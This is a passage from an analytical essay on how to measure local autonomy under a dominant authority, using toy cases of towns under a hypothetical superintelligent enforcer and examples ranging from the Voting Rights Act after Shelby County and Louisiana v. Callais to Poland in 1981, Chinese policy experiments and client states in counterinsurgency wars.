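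Billings, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout*, compared turnout within counties, between census blocks with a relatively high share of Black residents (above 11%) and blocks with none. They did this for covered and uncovered counties, before and after 2013. After the ruling, turnout in the blocks with more Black residents fell by about one percentage point relative to the blocks with none. The effect grew with each election up to 2018 and was larger in counties with many Black and Hispanic residents. The evidence for Hispanic voters was weaker.

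Billings and colleagues measured turnout only among people on a 2020 registration list. The list omits anyone officials had removed by then, so the study could miss one way local governments might have reduced voting. Komisarchik and White instead divided votes by the number of eligible citizens.

The results contradict each other less than the headlines do. Given its standard error, Komisarchik and White's estimate is compatible with anything from a widening of about 2.3 points to a narrowing of about 0.9, so a loss of one point would fit their data. All of this research is consistent with a small average effect that is larger in some places and builds up over time. Nobody has found a return to the mass exclusion of the early 1960s.

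### After *Louisiana v. Callais*

After preclearance ended, voters could still sue under Section 2, but in April 2026 the Supreme Court made suits over electoral districts much harder to win. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, it held six to three that a state is liable only if the evidence supports a strong inference that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Challengers who offer an alternative map must draw it without using race and meet the state's political goals. They must also separate the effects of race from those of party, which is difficult where most Black voters are Democrats and most white voters are Republicans.

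Louisiana's redistricting is an unusually explicit example of a legislature acting on what it expected a court to do. A federal judge had found that the state's 2022 map probably broke the law because it had only one majority-Black district. The state then drew a second one itself because, according to the Supreme Court's opinion, it reasonably expected that the judge would otherwise impose a map that would remove an incumbent the legislature wanted to protect. A month after the Court struck down the new map, Louisiana passed another that eliminated a majority-Black district (PBS News, *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district*, 2026). The legislature had drawn that district mainly to satisfy a court, and dropped it once it no longer expected a court to object.

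Other states responded differently. Ballotpedia's *A new congressional map is blocked in Alabama, coming soon in Louisiana* (2026) reported that new maps took effect in Florida and Tennessee in May, while South Carolina's Senate ended a special session without passing one. The Supreme Court later let Alabama redraw a district that a lower court had protected. The redistricting began before the April 2026 ruling. Donald Trump had already urged Texas to draw a map that would help Republicans keep control of Congress, and California had answered with one that favoured Democrats, according to PBS News. Anyone who simply compared maps from before and after the ruling would credit it with changes that had other causes.

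The Voting Rights Act still exists, but less of it is enforceable. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review a decision that stops private individuals and groups in seven states from suing under Section 208, which lets voters who are disabled or cannot read choose someone to help them vote (NPR, *Supreme Court allows a ruling that ends a tool*, 2026). *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights* (Wang, 2026) lists state voting rights acts among the few protections left.

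### What else changes when the enforcer goes

The removal test assumes that only the enforcer's power to intervene disappears, but in practice any other services the authority provided disappear too. Morris told Votebeat that preclearance had effectively given local officials access to federal expertise on how their plans would affect different groups of voters. A county that adopted a harmful rule after 2013 might have wanted it all along, or might not have known what it would do. A superintelligent enforcer that advised towns would make this problem larger, since a town might choose differently after the enforcer left only because the town had lost its best source of information.

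People also react to the enforcer's withdrawal itself. In the November 2026 midterms, Shomari Figures, a Black Democrat, kept his seat in the redrawn Alabama district, where a lower court had found that the new lines would give candidates preferred by Black voters "zero chance" of winning. NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026) attributes his victory to a strong year for Democrats and high Black turnout. An activist attributed the turnout partly to anger about the attacks on voting rights. The number of Black members of the House is still due to fall from 63 to 60, partly because of retirements and campaigns for other offices. If judges with expert evidence could misjudge one district a few months ahead, estimates of how whole societies would behave without an enforcer should have wide margins of error.

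The removal share can also understate an enforcer's influence when a second authority enforces similar limits. Suppose the towns in Case A had two enforcers, each with a limit of 8. Removing either one would change nothing, so the removal share would be zero for both, even though together they hold back two towns. After 2013, Section 2 and the federal courts were the second enforcer. The courts struck down North Carolina's law, although that took three years of litigation, and Komisarchik and White suggest that lawsuits may explain why some of the new ID laws later disappeared. The small changes in turnout after *Shelby County* therefore measure only what preclearance added to the other protections, which the *Callais* ruling has since weakened.

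Habits can also outlast the authority that produced them. Officials who have spent their careers under supervision may keep following the old rules, and they may wait to see whether the authority comes back. Komisarchik and White consider it possible that some places waited in this way. If so, a test soon after a withdrawal will find too little change, while one twenty years later will pick up new technologies, new parties and other changes since then. In Case B, the towns would stay at level 4 as long as they suspected the enforcer was still watching.

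### Never present, withdrawn or replaced

"Without the enforcer" can mean that it never existed, that it withdraws now, or that a rival takes its place. These baselines can give different answers for the same town. The table shows how many of the ten towns would have a different level under each baseline. It assumes that without any enforcer they would have kept their original preferences from 1 to 10, and that the rival enforces a limit of 5 that everyone knows.

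| Case | Enforcer withdraws now | Enforcer never existed | Rival with a limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: known limit of 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| B: limit of 8, believed to be 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: limit of 8, influenced leadership | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| D: assignment by lot (average) | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Asking what would happen if the enforcer withdrew now shows which of today's choices depend on its continued presence. Asking what would have happened if it had never existed is a better test of whether the towns' aims are their own, and it identifies Case C. The answer is also much harder to estimate, because the investigator has to reconstruct a history that did not happen, and the reconstruction becomes more speculative with every decade it covers.

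The Voting Rights Act shows how different the first two baselines can be. In the spring before it became law, only 7% of Mississippi's Black citizens of voting age were registered to vote. Black registration rates then rose by nearly 70% on average within three years. By 2013 the same places had established Black voters, officials and campaign organisations, and literacy tests were illegal everywhere. The effect of withdrawing preclearance at that point is little guide to what Mississippi would have been like if the Act had never passed. A finding that turnout hardly changed after 2013 is therefore no evidence that federal supervision never mattered.

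When people decide whether to accept an enforcer, the most realistic baseline is often the rival that might replace it. The machine in the night-watchman essay stops anyone from building another superintelligence, so removing it might soon bring a competitor with different limits. In Case A, five towns would have different levels under the rival, and all five would be further from what they want. A high removal share can therefore mean that the present enforcer leaves towns freer than the likely alternative would.

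The same is true if the enforcer prevents catastrophe. Suppose that without it the towns would threaten one another, and each would need at least level 7 to defend itself. Starting from Case A, the towns that prefer 1 to 6 would have to move up to 7, those that prefer 7 and 8 would not change, and the last two would rise to 9 and 10. Eight of the ten towns would change, for a removal share of 0.8. Only two of the eight would get closer to what they want, while the other six would lose a choice that the enforcer had protected.

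An investigator should therefore record the direction of each change as well as the number of changes. The assessment also depends on who counts as the local actor. The end of preclearance gave state legislatures more freedom to write election rules, but it removed a protection for Black voters, who have their own claim to self-government. A single figure for the autonomy of "Texas" or "Alabama" would hide this conflict.

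### Poland in December 1981

The test also has to specify whether it removes the enforcer's intention to intervene or only the local actor's belief that it will. Poland's communist government depended on the Soviet Union, which had sent troops to crush reform in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. From 1980 the government faced Solidarity, an independent trade union that grew to nearly ten million members. On the night of 12 December 1981, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the prime minister and party leader, imposed martial law. Soldiers occupied the streets, and the authorities interned thousands of activists. Jaruzelski later defended this as the lesser evil, saying it had saved Poland from a Soviet invasion.

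Documents released after the Soviet Union collapsed suggest that Moscow was not planning to invade Poland in December 1981. According to the 10 December minutes of the Politburo, the Soviet party's top decision-making body, KGB head Yuri Andropov said that the Soviet Union did not intend to send troops and should hold to that even if Solidarity came to power. He was worried about Western economic and political retaliation. Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, said that sending troops would be a catastrophe, and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, also opposed it.

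The same minutes show how a false belief could have arisen. Members discussed a report that Jaruzelski was relying on a promise of military help from Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the Soviet commander of the Warsaw Pact's forces. Andropov replied that Kulikov had been wrong if he had spoken of sending troops. If Jaruzelski expected an invasion, Poland was close to Case B, because the limit existed mainly in the minds of the people who obeyed it.

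Historians dispute whether Jaruzelski expected the Soviets to intervene. Notes kept by Kulikov's aide, Viktor Anoshkin, which came to light at a conference in Poland in 1997, indicate that Jaruzelski asked for Soviet military support in case martial law failed and learned that none would come. On that reading, he was more afraid that the Soviet army would stay away than that it would come, and he acted to keep his own party in power. Jaruzelski denied asking for troops.

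It is also uncertain whether the Politburo would have kept to its decision not to send troops. In August 1980, a Soviet commission had proposed preparing several divisions and calling up as many as 100,000 reservists for possible use in Poland. That December, Warsaw Pact forces prepared to enter the country under cover of an exercise, but Moscow held them back. By the time of the December 1981 minutes, Soviet leaders had pressed Jaruzelski for months to crack down and expected him to do it soon. The minutes therefore do not show what they would have decided if he had refused, or if martial law had collapsed into civil war.

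The result of the removal test depends on which account is right and what one imagines removing. If Jaruzelski sincerely feared an invasion, a credible Soviet promise to stay out might have prevented martial law. If the notes are accurate, he imposed it after learning that no troops would come, so the promise would have changed little. Removing Soviet economic and political support as well might have brought down his government. Without Soviet power in the 1940s, Poland would probably not have had a communist government at all.

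At the end of the 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev made it clear that the Soviet Union would no longer use force to control its allies, which was close to a withdrawal. In the partly free elections of June 1989, Solidarity won all but one of the seats it was allowed to contest. This is strong evidence of what Polish voters wanted by then, but weaker evidence about the choices of 1981, because the economy had since deteriorated and the leadership in Moscow had changed.

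The effect of believing that the Soviet Union might invade is easier to see in Solidarity than in Jaruzelski. Solidarity's advisers spoke of a "self-limiting revolution". For much of 1980 and 1981, its leaders avoided demanding that the party give up power or that Poland leave the Warsaw Pact, largely because they remembered the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia. They didn't know that the Politburo had decided against invading Poland, so the decision didn't change what they thought they could do.

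## Diversity of outcomes

Comparing towns with one another is much easier than estimating what they would do without an enforcer, which requires a rare event such as the end of preclearance, or documents as revealing as the Politburo's minutes. Towns that are free and want different things should end up with different taxes, schools and technologies. If they are all alike, an observer may suspect that someone else is choosing for them.

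If towns under a dominant authority all have similar outcomes, that could mean they are not free, but it could also mean that they want the same things or have reasons to match their neighbours. Diverse outcomes are evidence of freedom only if an observer can rule out other causes of diversity.

### Variance

A set of outcomes is more diverse if it contains more different outcomes, if the towns are spread more evenly over them, and if the outcomes are further apart. The entropy of choices ignores distance. It is 1 bit whether five towns choose level 1 and five choose level 2, or five choose level 1 and five choose level 10. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, does take distance into account:

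variance = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

Here *x*ᵢ is town *i*'s level and *x̄* is the average level. The variance is 0.25 for the first group of towns and 20.25 for the second.

Without an enforcer, the ten towns choose levels 1 to 10, which gives a variance of 8.25. The variance falls to 6.16 in Case A, where the known limit holds back only two towns, and to 1.04 in Cases B and C. An observer would be right to treat the low variance in B and C as a reason to investigate, but could not use it to tell the two cases apart.

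In Case D, where the towns decide nothing, the variance is again 8.25, the same as with no enforcer, so variance, like entropy, can't be used to detect the lottery.

### Federal grants in the United States

The best direct test of the inference comes from American grant programmes. Anderson and Potoski (2016), in *Agency Structure and the Distribution of Federal Spending*, asked whether agencies that politicians designed to be independent spend money differently from those designed for political control. In their example, an agency funds disease research. If its officials have more leeway, an outsider can't predict which laboratories they will favour without knowing their preferences and the merits of each proposal, but can predict that their awards will vary more widely around the number expected from politics and demographics.

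Anderson and Potoski counted the new awards that 68 agencies made in each congressional district from 1983 to 2002. They scored each agency's independence on features such as whether its head serves a fixed term, how far it is from the president in the chain of command, and how many political appointees it has relative to career managers. The National Science Foundation scored among the most independent agencies and the Centers for Disease Control among the least.

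They then estimated two equations together. In simplified form, the first gives the expected number of awards:

awards = *α* + *B*₁*X* + *B*₂*P* + *B*₃(*X* × *P*) + *B*₄*W* + *τ*

*X* stands for the political circumstances of the district and its representative, such as a close election or a seat on a powerful committee. *P* is the agency's independence, *W* is the district's demographics, and *τ* is the deviation from the expected number. If independent agencies were less responsive to politicians, *B*₃ would offset *B*₁. The second equation describes how widely the deviations spread:

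Var(*τ*) = exp(*θ* + *γP*)

A positive *γ* means that awards by more independent agencies are more scattered.

The estimates of *B*₃ were mostly indistinguishable from zero, so independent agencies seemed to respond to politicians about as much as other agencies did. But *γ* was clearly positive, and an increase of one standard deviation in independence raised the standard deviation of awards around the expected number from 69 to 103. Anderson and Potoski conclude that independence gives agencies a wider range of options, which they may use while keeping their overseers satisfied.

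The finding about responsiveness is less certain than the one about variance. When Anderson and Potoski measured independence by political appointees alone, they found more evidence that the less independent agencies followed politicians' wishes. Berry and Gersen, in *Agency Design and Political Control*, also studied the distribution of federal money and found that politicisation of senior staff does affect how responsive agencies are.

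The variance result held in several checks, but it was only just statistically significant in the one that controlled for lasting features of a district, such as a research university. It does not hold for every kind of independence, since awards varied less at agencies with boards, fixed terms and longer terms for their heads, perhaps because their leadership was more stable.

Another difficulty is that the first equation explained less than 1% of the variation without information on a district's earlier awards. The scatter therefore includes the effects of anything the equation left out, such as a surge of good applications, as well as the officials' own choices. Independent agencies also made more awards on average, and larger counts usually vary more. Anderson and Potoski got similar results using dollar amounts and logarithms of the counts, but they warn that logarithms can also create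 a false relationship.

The method would be hard to apply to a single enforcer. Anderson and Potoski could compare many agencies with different degrees of independence under the same overseers, but an observer of the ten towns has only one enforcer, which may treat all the towns alike. The method also attributes to the agency any variation that the observer cannot explain, which in Case D would include variation caused by the lottery.

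### Diversity ordered from above

A central government can produce local diversity on purpose, as China's does. Since the 1980s, Chinese ministries have routinely tried out new policies in a few places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. A ministry publishes guidelines and usually assigns the policy to "experimentation points", where local governments write their own implementation plans. Neighbouring cities can therefore have quite different rules for years. Heilmann (2008), in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, calls this "experimentation under hierarchy".

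*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to identify 633 policy experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions launched between 1980 and 2020. One was a carbon-trading scheme that began in five large cities and two provinces in 2011 and that the government extended to the whole country in 2021. The regional differences in climate policy a few years after it began came from this central programme, though an outsider might have taken them for local choice.

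The choice of experiment sites often had little to do with what local people wanted. China's planning commission says sites should be fairly representative, but in 80.7% of the experiments they were richer on average than the places left out. When a new minister had once worked in a province, the ministry assigned that province 28.8% more experiments. Prefectures with recent social or political unrest were less likely to take part. Local leaders with better chances of promotion joined more experiments, and those who took part in successful ones were more likely to be promoted. Wang and Yang estimate that such political factors explain nearly half of the bias towards richer sites.

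Ambitious leaders also made their versions of a policy more distinctive. Wang and Yang measured how closely each local government's documents resembled those of places that had joined the same experiment earlier. Leaders with stronger career incentives produced less similar documents, which Wang and Yang interpret as a way to signal effort and earn political credit. If so, this is an anticipated reaction that increases diversity. In most of the examples so far, local actors converge on what an authority will tolerate, but when an authority rewards originality, their efforts to please it will produce variety.

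Some of the diversity still originates locally. About 40% of the experiments were at least partly open to volunteers, and local governments worked out many of the details. Wang and Yang's data leave out local initiatives that never won central approval, so they understate how much local governments do on their own. Heilmann credits the system with stimulating growth where political elites could benefit from new kinds of business, but finds that it largely failed to provide social goods.

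Some evidence supports the original inference too. The number of new experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020, and Wang and Yang attribute part of the decline to ministries taking direct control of their local offices. So tighter control did reduce this kind of variety. But *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, which examines two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment, argues that top-down pressure under Xi Jinping has turned experimentation from a choice into an obligation. A city that experiments because it has to shows little independence, even if its policies are original.

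A superintelligent enforcer might have its own reasons to want diversity. Bostrom suggests that a machine singleton could use evolutionary algorithms and other means to increase its internal diversity if that served its goals. He also suggests that a good singleton might maintain different societies in different regions, so that a failing society could learn from the others. This could be a sensible precaution, but the enforcer might have to stop a town from copying its neighbour, in which case the town would lose autonomy while the variance in outcomes stayed high.

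### Uniformity without control

If all ten towns sincerely preferred level 4 and chose it freely, the variance would be zero. Bostrom considers a similar possibility on a much larger scale, in which all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept the same basic values. He would count the result as a singleton, since the shared values and the people who hold them would together form an agency in his broad sense. But no separate authority would have to impose the values on anyone.

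Independent actors also copy one another. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), explain why organisations in the same field come to look alike. Sometimes a government or a powerful partner forces them to. Organisations that are unsure what to do also imitate ones that seem successful, and professionals with the same training bring the same ideas to different employers. Only the first explanation requires someone with power over the organisations.

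John Meyer and three fellow sociologists applied a similar argument to countries in *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997). They imagine explorers discovering an unknown island society, and predict that it would soon have the usual government ministries, schools and official statistics. In their view, countries adopt these things largely because a worldwide culture defines what a proper state looks like. They add that the resemblance is often superficial, since a poor country may copy a constitution or school curriculum that it cannot put into practice. An observer who compared only official institutions would therefore overestimate how similar countries are.

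Trade and travel give neighbours another reason to match. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, while Norway and Finland, across its land borders, drove on the right. About 83% of voters in a 1955 referendum wanted to stay on the left, but the Swedish parliament later decided to switch. The change made Scandinavia more uniform, but Sweden's own institutions chose it without orders from a foreign power.

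In Bolivia, public investment became more uniform across municipalities after the central government gave up control. *Does decentralization increase government responsiveness to local needs?* (Faguet, 2004) examines a 1994 reform that doubled the municipalities' share of national tax revenue to 20% and put them in charge of local schools, clinics, roads and other infrastructure. From 1991 to 1993, when the central government made most of the decisions, half of the country's 311 municipalities received no public investment, while a few received enormous sums. From 1994 to 1996, every municipality invested something, and more than two-thirds invested between 100 and 300 bolivianos per person.

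Much of that evenness came from the reform, which distributed the money strictly by population. The later figures also exclude what the central government spent. But the municipalities chose what to spend the money on, and their priorities were very different from the central government's. Transport, energy and two other categories had made up 73% of central investment, whereas education, urban development, and water and sanitation made up 79% of local investment. *Does decentralization increase responsiveness to local needs?*, an earlier version of the study, found that the changes followed measures of need. For example, investment in education rose where more people were illiterate. The spread of investment per person, taken alone, would therefore have wrongly suggested that Bolivia had become less free.

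Free local governments may also differ more than their preferences justify. Callander and Harstad's *Experimentation in Federal Systems* models districts that can learn from one another's policies. The districts would do best as a group if their experiments were similar enough for neighbours to use the results, but each district picks a policy that is less useful to the others, to discourage them from waiting and copying it. A central government that later harmonises policy can give them a reason to converge. In this model, uniformity is a sign of central control, but some of the diversity it replaces came from strategy rather than different preferences.

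### Whose wishes the outcomes follow

A better measure than the spread of outcomes is how closely they follow what each town wants. If *w*ᵢ is the level town *i* wants and *w̄* is the average, a simple version is the slope

*b* = Σ(*w*ᵢ − *w̄*)(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*) / Σ(*w*ᵢ − *w̄*)²

This is the average rise in a town's actual level for each extra level it wants. The table's calculation uses what the towns want now and what they wanted before the enforcer arrived, and assumes they originally preferred levels 1 to 10.

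| Case | Slope on present wishes | Slope on original wishes |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 1 | 1 |
| A: known limit of 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B: limit of 8, believed to be 4 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| C: limit of 8, influenced leadership | 1 | 0.28 |
| D: assignment by lot (average) | 0 | 0 |

The slope identifies Case D, and the gap between the two columns identifies Case C. Correlation would be less useful here because it is 0.79 in Case B, which looks fairly healthy even though six towns are holding back.

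Like high goal revelation, a slope of 1 does not guarantee that towns get what they want, so an observer should also check the average gap between wishes and outcomes. Ten towns are too few to give much confidence in the slope. In a single lottery, chance alone would often produce a slope of about 0.3 or -0.3, and only repeated decisions would bring the average slope close to 0.

To find out whether outcomes follow the enforcer's wishes instead, the observer can add those wishes to the calculation:

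*x*ᵢ = *a* + *b* *w*ᵢ + *c* *e*ᵢ + error

Here *e*ᵢ is the level the enforcer wants for town *i*, and *b* now measures the effect of the town's wishes with the enforcer's held constant. If towns fully control their outcomes, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0. If the enforcer fully controls them to suit its own wishes, *b* is 0 and *c* is 1. In a lottery, both are 0 on average, because a lottery ignores the towns' wishes and the enforcer's wishes for particular towns. The enforcer still controls the towns in Case D, so a low *c* does not prove autonomy when *b* is also low.

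This calculation needs data on what each town wanted, what the enforcer wanted, and what happened across many decisions. Outcomes are usually the easiest to observe. Anderson and Potoski had good data on awards and on the political circumstances that would make members of Congress want them, but no measure of what the agencies themselves wanted, so they had to rely on scatter.

Surveys, referendums and old council votes can show what towns want, if people answered and voted without fear. Faguet used measures of need, such as illiteracy, which are harder to manipulate. But a town may not want what an outsider thinks it needs.

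The enforcer's wishes are harder to establish. Its mandate may state what it forbids, but in Case C the enforcer also affected choices well inside the limit. The observer also needs those wishes to vary. If the enforcer wants level 4 for every town, its wishes cannot explain differences between towns, and the observer can estimate *c* only by comparing several policies or periods.

Even with perfect data, a slope of 1 would not show that residents govern themselves. In Faguet's model of central and local government, local government always knows what the typical resident wants, while central government guesses correctly with probability *p*. If both have the same costs and *p* is 1, central government provides exactly what each local government would have chosen. Similarly, a superintelligent enforcer that knew every town's wishes and chose to satisfy them would produce a slope of 1 even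 if it had abolished the councils.

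## Dependence and refusal in client states

Autonomy is easiest to detect when an authority and a local actor disagree, and client states provide many examples. A client state is formally independent but relies on a stronger patron for its security or survival. Researchers can measure its independence by looking at the troops, alliances, aid and trade that would let the patron apply pressure. They can also check who got their way when the two wanted different things.

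### Measuring the patron's hold

*Regional hierarchy* (Lake 2009) describes many relations between states as hierarchies. The dominant state provides order, such as protection from attack, and the subordinate state accepts a duty to obey certain commands in return. The hierarchy is stronger when these commands cover more matters. For example, a country might let the United States veto its alliances but not accept an order to go to war.

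Lake measured American hierarchy from 1950 to 2000 with two indicators for security and two for the economy.

| Index | Indicator | Calculation | Highest in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Troops | US troops in the country divided by its population | Panama |
| Security | Lack of independent alliances | 1/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the number of the country's allies that are not also US allies; 0 if it has no alliance with the US | Nearly all of the Americas and Western Europe |
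| Economic | Currency | Four steps: floating; crawling peg to the dollar; fixed to the dollar; dollar adopted or currency board | 11 countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
| Economic | Trade dependence | Trade with the US as a share of GDP, minus the shares for Britain, China, France and Russia; 0 if negative | Canada |

Lake scales each indicator so that its highest value in 1995 is 1, then adds each pair to make a security index and an economic index. In 1995, Panama was the most subordinate country in security and Canada was the most subordinate economically.

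A US ally with no allies outside the American network scores 1 on the alliance indicator, and one with four outside allies scores 0.2. The indicator counts only formal alliances, so it leaves out Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Israel. Lake acknowledges that these omissions are errors, since all three are American allies in practice.

In *Escape from the State of Nature*, Lake (2007) found that states under a dominant state's authority spend significantly less on defence, relative to GDP, than other states. He concludes that they trade some sovereignty for protection. They are also more open to trade and more likely to follow the dominant state into its wars, though often only symbolically.

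These findings are less secure because hierarchies cluster by region. When Lake's analysis adds a separate term for each region, the effects of hierarchy are usually no longer statistically significant. He attributes this to the difficulty of separating a country's own subordination from its region's. Another possible explanation is that countries in a peaceful region would spend little on defence whoever protected them.

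Low defence spending can also be a form of defiance. The United States long pressed its European allies to spend more, and NATO members had to justify any shortfall from their targets in an annual review. An ally that missed its target while relying on American protection was both dependent and disobedient.

Shea (2025), in *Measuring Hierarchy*, developed newer measures of American economic and security hierarchy using a Bayesian latent measurement model. This method treats hierarchy as a hidden quantity and infers it from things researchers can observe, including trade dependence, foreign aid, alliances and troop deployments. In a simple model of this type, indicator *j* for country *i* is

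*y*ᵢⱼ = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*h*ᵢ + error

Here *h*ᵢ is country *i*'s hidden level of hierarchy, and *b*ⱼ is how strongly indicator *j* reflects it. The model estimates *b*ⱼ from how the indicators vary together, whereas Lake gives his indicators equal weight. The model also produces a range of probable values for each country, so a researcher can tell whether the difference between two countries is larger than the uncertainty. But a researcher cannot tell from the statistics what *h* measures. If aid, trade and troops go together partly because two countries are friends, *h* will measure friendship as well as control.

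Lake and Shea each measure the hold of a single patron, while Weber (2019), in *Measuring Hierarchy in the European Union and Eastern Partnership Countries*, compares three. His Hierarchy and Resilience Index measures how well countries in Europe and Eurasia resist Russian, Chinese and American influence, using indicators of security, diplomacy, economics and information. Comparing patrons is useful because a client with several possible ones can play them off against one another. Weber found that Chinese economic power had shifted Central Asia, that Russia had few non-military tools in the Caucasus, and that Russian influence in Central and Eastern Europe was limited to Belarus.

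### Why a hold is not the same as its use

A country can have few ties to a powerful neighbour and still be in danger from it. Weber concluded in 2019 that Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine had left Russia's hierarchy so completely that they were effectively European and American outposts. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

Clients with very close ties to a dominant state do not always obey it. Panama's military ruler, Manuel Noriega, refused to give up power under heavy American pressure, even though thousands of American troops were based in his country. The United States removed him in 1989 with an invasion launched partly from those bases. Canada ranked first on Lake's economic index, but it stayed out of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

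Lake intends his indices to measure authority that subordinates accept, not just the power to coerce them. He argues that a government that fails to find other trading partners over many years has tacitly accepted the dominant state's influence. Some governments may have accepted it, but others have no good alternative. Canada, for example, trades heavily with the United States largely because of geography. A country's score would be the same whether it welcomed its dependence, could not avoid it, or feared what would happen if it tried to end it.

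Like the Regional Authority Index, an index of this kind would give the ten towns the same score in Cases A, B and C. To compare their autonomy, an observer would have to look at what happens when a town and the enforcer disagree.

### Requests to local governments

The political scientist Barbara Elias has studied such disagreements in wars where a foreign power sent troops to help a local government defeat insurgents. In the *Methodology* chapter of her book *Why Allies Rebel* (2020), she describes examining thousands of American, Indian and Soviet government documents about the day-to-day workings of these alliances. She identified 460 policy requests to local governments and coded how far the governments complied. She also coded conditions she expected to affect compliance, such as whether the two sides wanted the same thing.

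For example, American officials asked Iraq's government to act against sectarianism and corruption, and Afghanistan's to fight the drug trade. Elias lists the requests in four chapters of the same book: *The USA in Vietnam*, *The USA in Iraq*, *The USA in Afghanistan* and *The USSR in Afghanistan*. The other 80 requests were from India to Sri Lanka.

| Intervention | Period of the requests | Number of requests |
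|---|---|---|
| United States in Vietnam | 1964–73 | 105 |
| United States in Iraq | 2004–10 | 106 |
| United States in Afghanistan | 2001–11 | 148 |
| Soviet Union in Afghanistan | 1978–80 | 21 |
| India in Sri Lanka | Late 1980s | 80 |

Elias (2020), in *Conclusion*, reports that local governments complied with about a third of the requests, complied in part with another third, and did not comply with the rest. The proportions were similar in each war. The South Vietnamese government was about as hard to direct as the others, even though Lake calls Vietnam an extreme subordinate of the United States during the war and more than half a million American troops were there at the war's height.

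The figures depend on what the intervening power's officials thought worth writing down. An American diplomat might have reported partial compliance where the local minister saw a fair compromise. The figures also depend on which governments release their files. In *Coercing an Ally* (Porter, 2019), Elias explains that she could not study some wars in the same detail because the regimes in power were less open, so she used secondary accounts for Cuba's intervention in Angola, Egypt's in Yemen, Syria's in Lebanon and Vietnam's in Cambodia. As a result, 439 of the 460 requests came from two democracies. Dictatorships may treat their clients differently. The similar rate for the Soviet Union is some evidence against this, but it rests on only 21 requests.

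### When local governments comply

Elias argues in her dissertation, *The Critical Ally*, that whether a client complies with a request depends both on whether it agrees with the request and on whether the patron could carry out the policy alone. The table gives the response her theory predicts.

| | Patron can act alone | Patron needs the local government |
|---|---|---|
| **Both want the policy** | Local government leaves the work to the patron | Local government complies |
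| **Only the patron wants it** | Local government takes part | Local government refuses |

Suppose the patron and the local government both want soldiers to guard a road, and the patron has enough troops to do it. The local government can spare its own soldiers by doing nothing, which economists call free-riding. If it dislikes a policy that the patron can carry out alone, it has a reason to take part so that the patron does not bypass it. But it can block an unwanted law that only it can pass.

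In *The likelihood of local allies free-riding*, Elias examined 144 American requests for local governments in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan to contribute to security that would benefit the whole alliance. The governments free-rode on 45% of the requests, and whether they did so depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefits. A government that free-rides is serving its own interests, but it may still want the same policy as the United States. A better test of substantive autonomy therefore counts only the requests on which the two governments wanted different things.

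Even those refusals can be misread, because a government with too few trained officials may fail to carry out a reform it was willing to accept, and a document may record only that nothing happened. Danger also affects compliance, which rose sharply in South Vietnam after the Tet Offensive of 1968, when communist forces attacked cities across the country. Fear may have made the government more willing to obey, or the attacks may have persuaded it that the Americans were right about what needed doing.

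The patrons in these wars were much stronger than their clients but also depended on them. Elias points out in Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Local Partners Are Not Proxies* that the United States needed local politicians to pass laws and take over security, since otherwise its occupation might never end. It could not easily replace them, so its threats to withhold aid were not very credible. Elias (2020) notes in *Introduction* that even nominal legal sovereignty gave local governments political opportunities. A patron that wants to leave behind a legitimate government damages its own project each time it openly overrules that government, so a client's nominal powers can become real when the patron needs them to be respected.

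India was far larger and richer than Sri Lanka, but it could not win its war there without Sri Lanka's cooperation. In an interview for Perry World House's *Why Allies Rebel* (2020), Elias describes how India first supported Tamil insurgents against the Sri Lankan government, then lost control of them, changed sides and sent its army to help end the war. The insurgents it had trained killed more than a thousand Indian soldiers. The Sri Lankan government took India's money and weapons, but at one point it worked with the insurgents to make the Indians leave.

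An enforcer that could do everything itself would not have this weakness, and only the first column of the table would apply. Towns that agreed with the enforcer would tend to leave the work to it, while towns that disagreed would tend to take part, hoping to keep some influence. A refusal would then be more likely to come from a town that wanted the policy than from one that did not.

### Missing requests and harmless refusals

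A count of refusals includes only the requests a patron makes. Suppose a patron wants 90 changes, of which the client would accept 45 and refuse 45. If the patron asks for all of them, the refusal rate is 50%. If the patron foresees 30 of the refusals and doesn't ask for those changes, it makes 60 requests and the client refuses 15, or 25%. If the client foresees 30 of the changes it would accept and makes them unasked, the patron again makes 60 requests, but the client refuses 45, or 75%.

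The same client could have a refusal rate of 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on which side, if either, anticipates the other. The highest rate comes from a client that does much of what the patron wants before anyone asks. To correct for this, an investigator would need evidence of requests that officials considered and dropped, such as drafts or the minutes of internal meetings.

The Soviet war in Afghanistan shows how tighter control can make requests disappear. All 21 Soviet requests that Elias identified date from 1978 to 1980. Soviet troops entered the country in December 1979, killed its president, Hafizullah Amin, and replaced him with Babrak Karmal. Moscow then stopped asking its Afghan partners for new reforms and carried out its policies through Soviet agents inside the Kabul government. A count of refusals would have fallen as the Afghan government lost control.

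A patron may also tolerate refusals that cost it little. They make the client look independent, which can help the client's leaders at home and improve the patron's reputation abroad. An observer could allow for this by weighting each request by its importance to the patron:

weighted refusal rate = Σ *s*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *s*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the importance of request *i*, and *r*ᵢ is 1 if the client refuses it and 0 if it complies. Suppose a patron makes nine trivial requests, each with an importance of 1, and one vital request with an importance of 91. A client that refuses five of the trivial requests and grants the rest has a simple refusal rate of 50% but a weighted rate of 5%.

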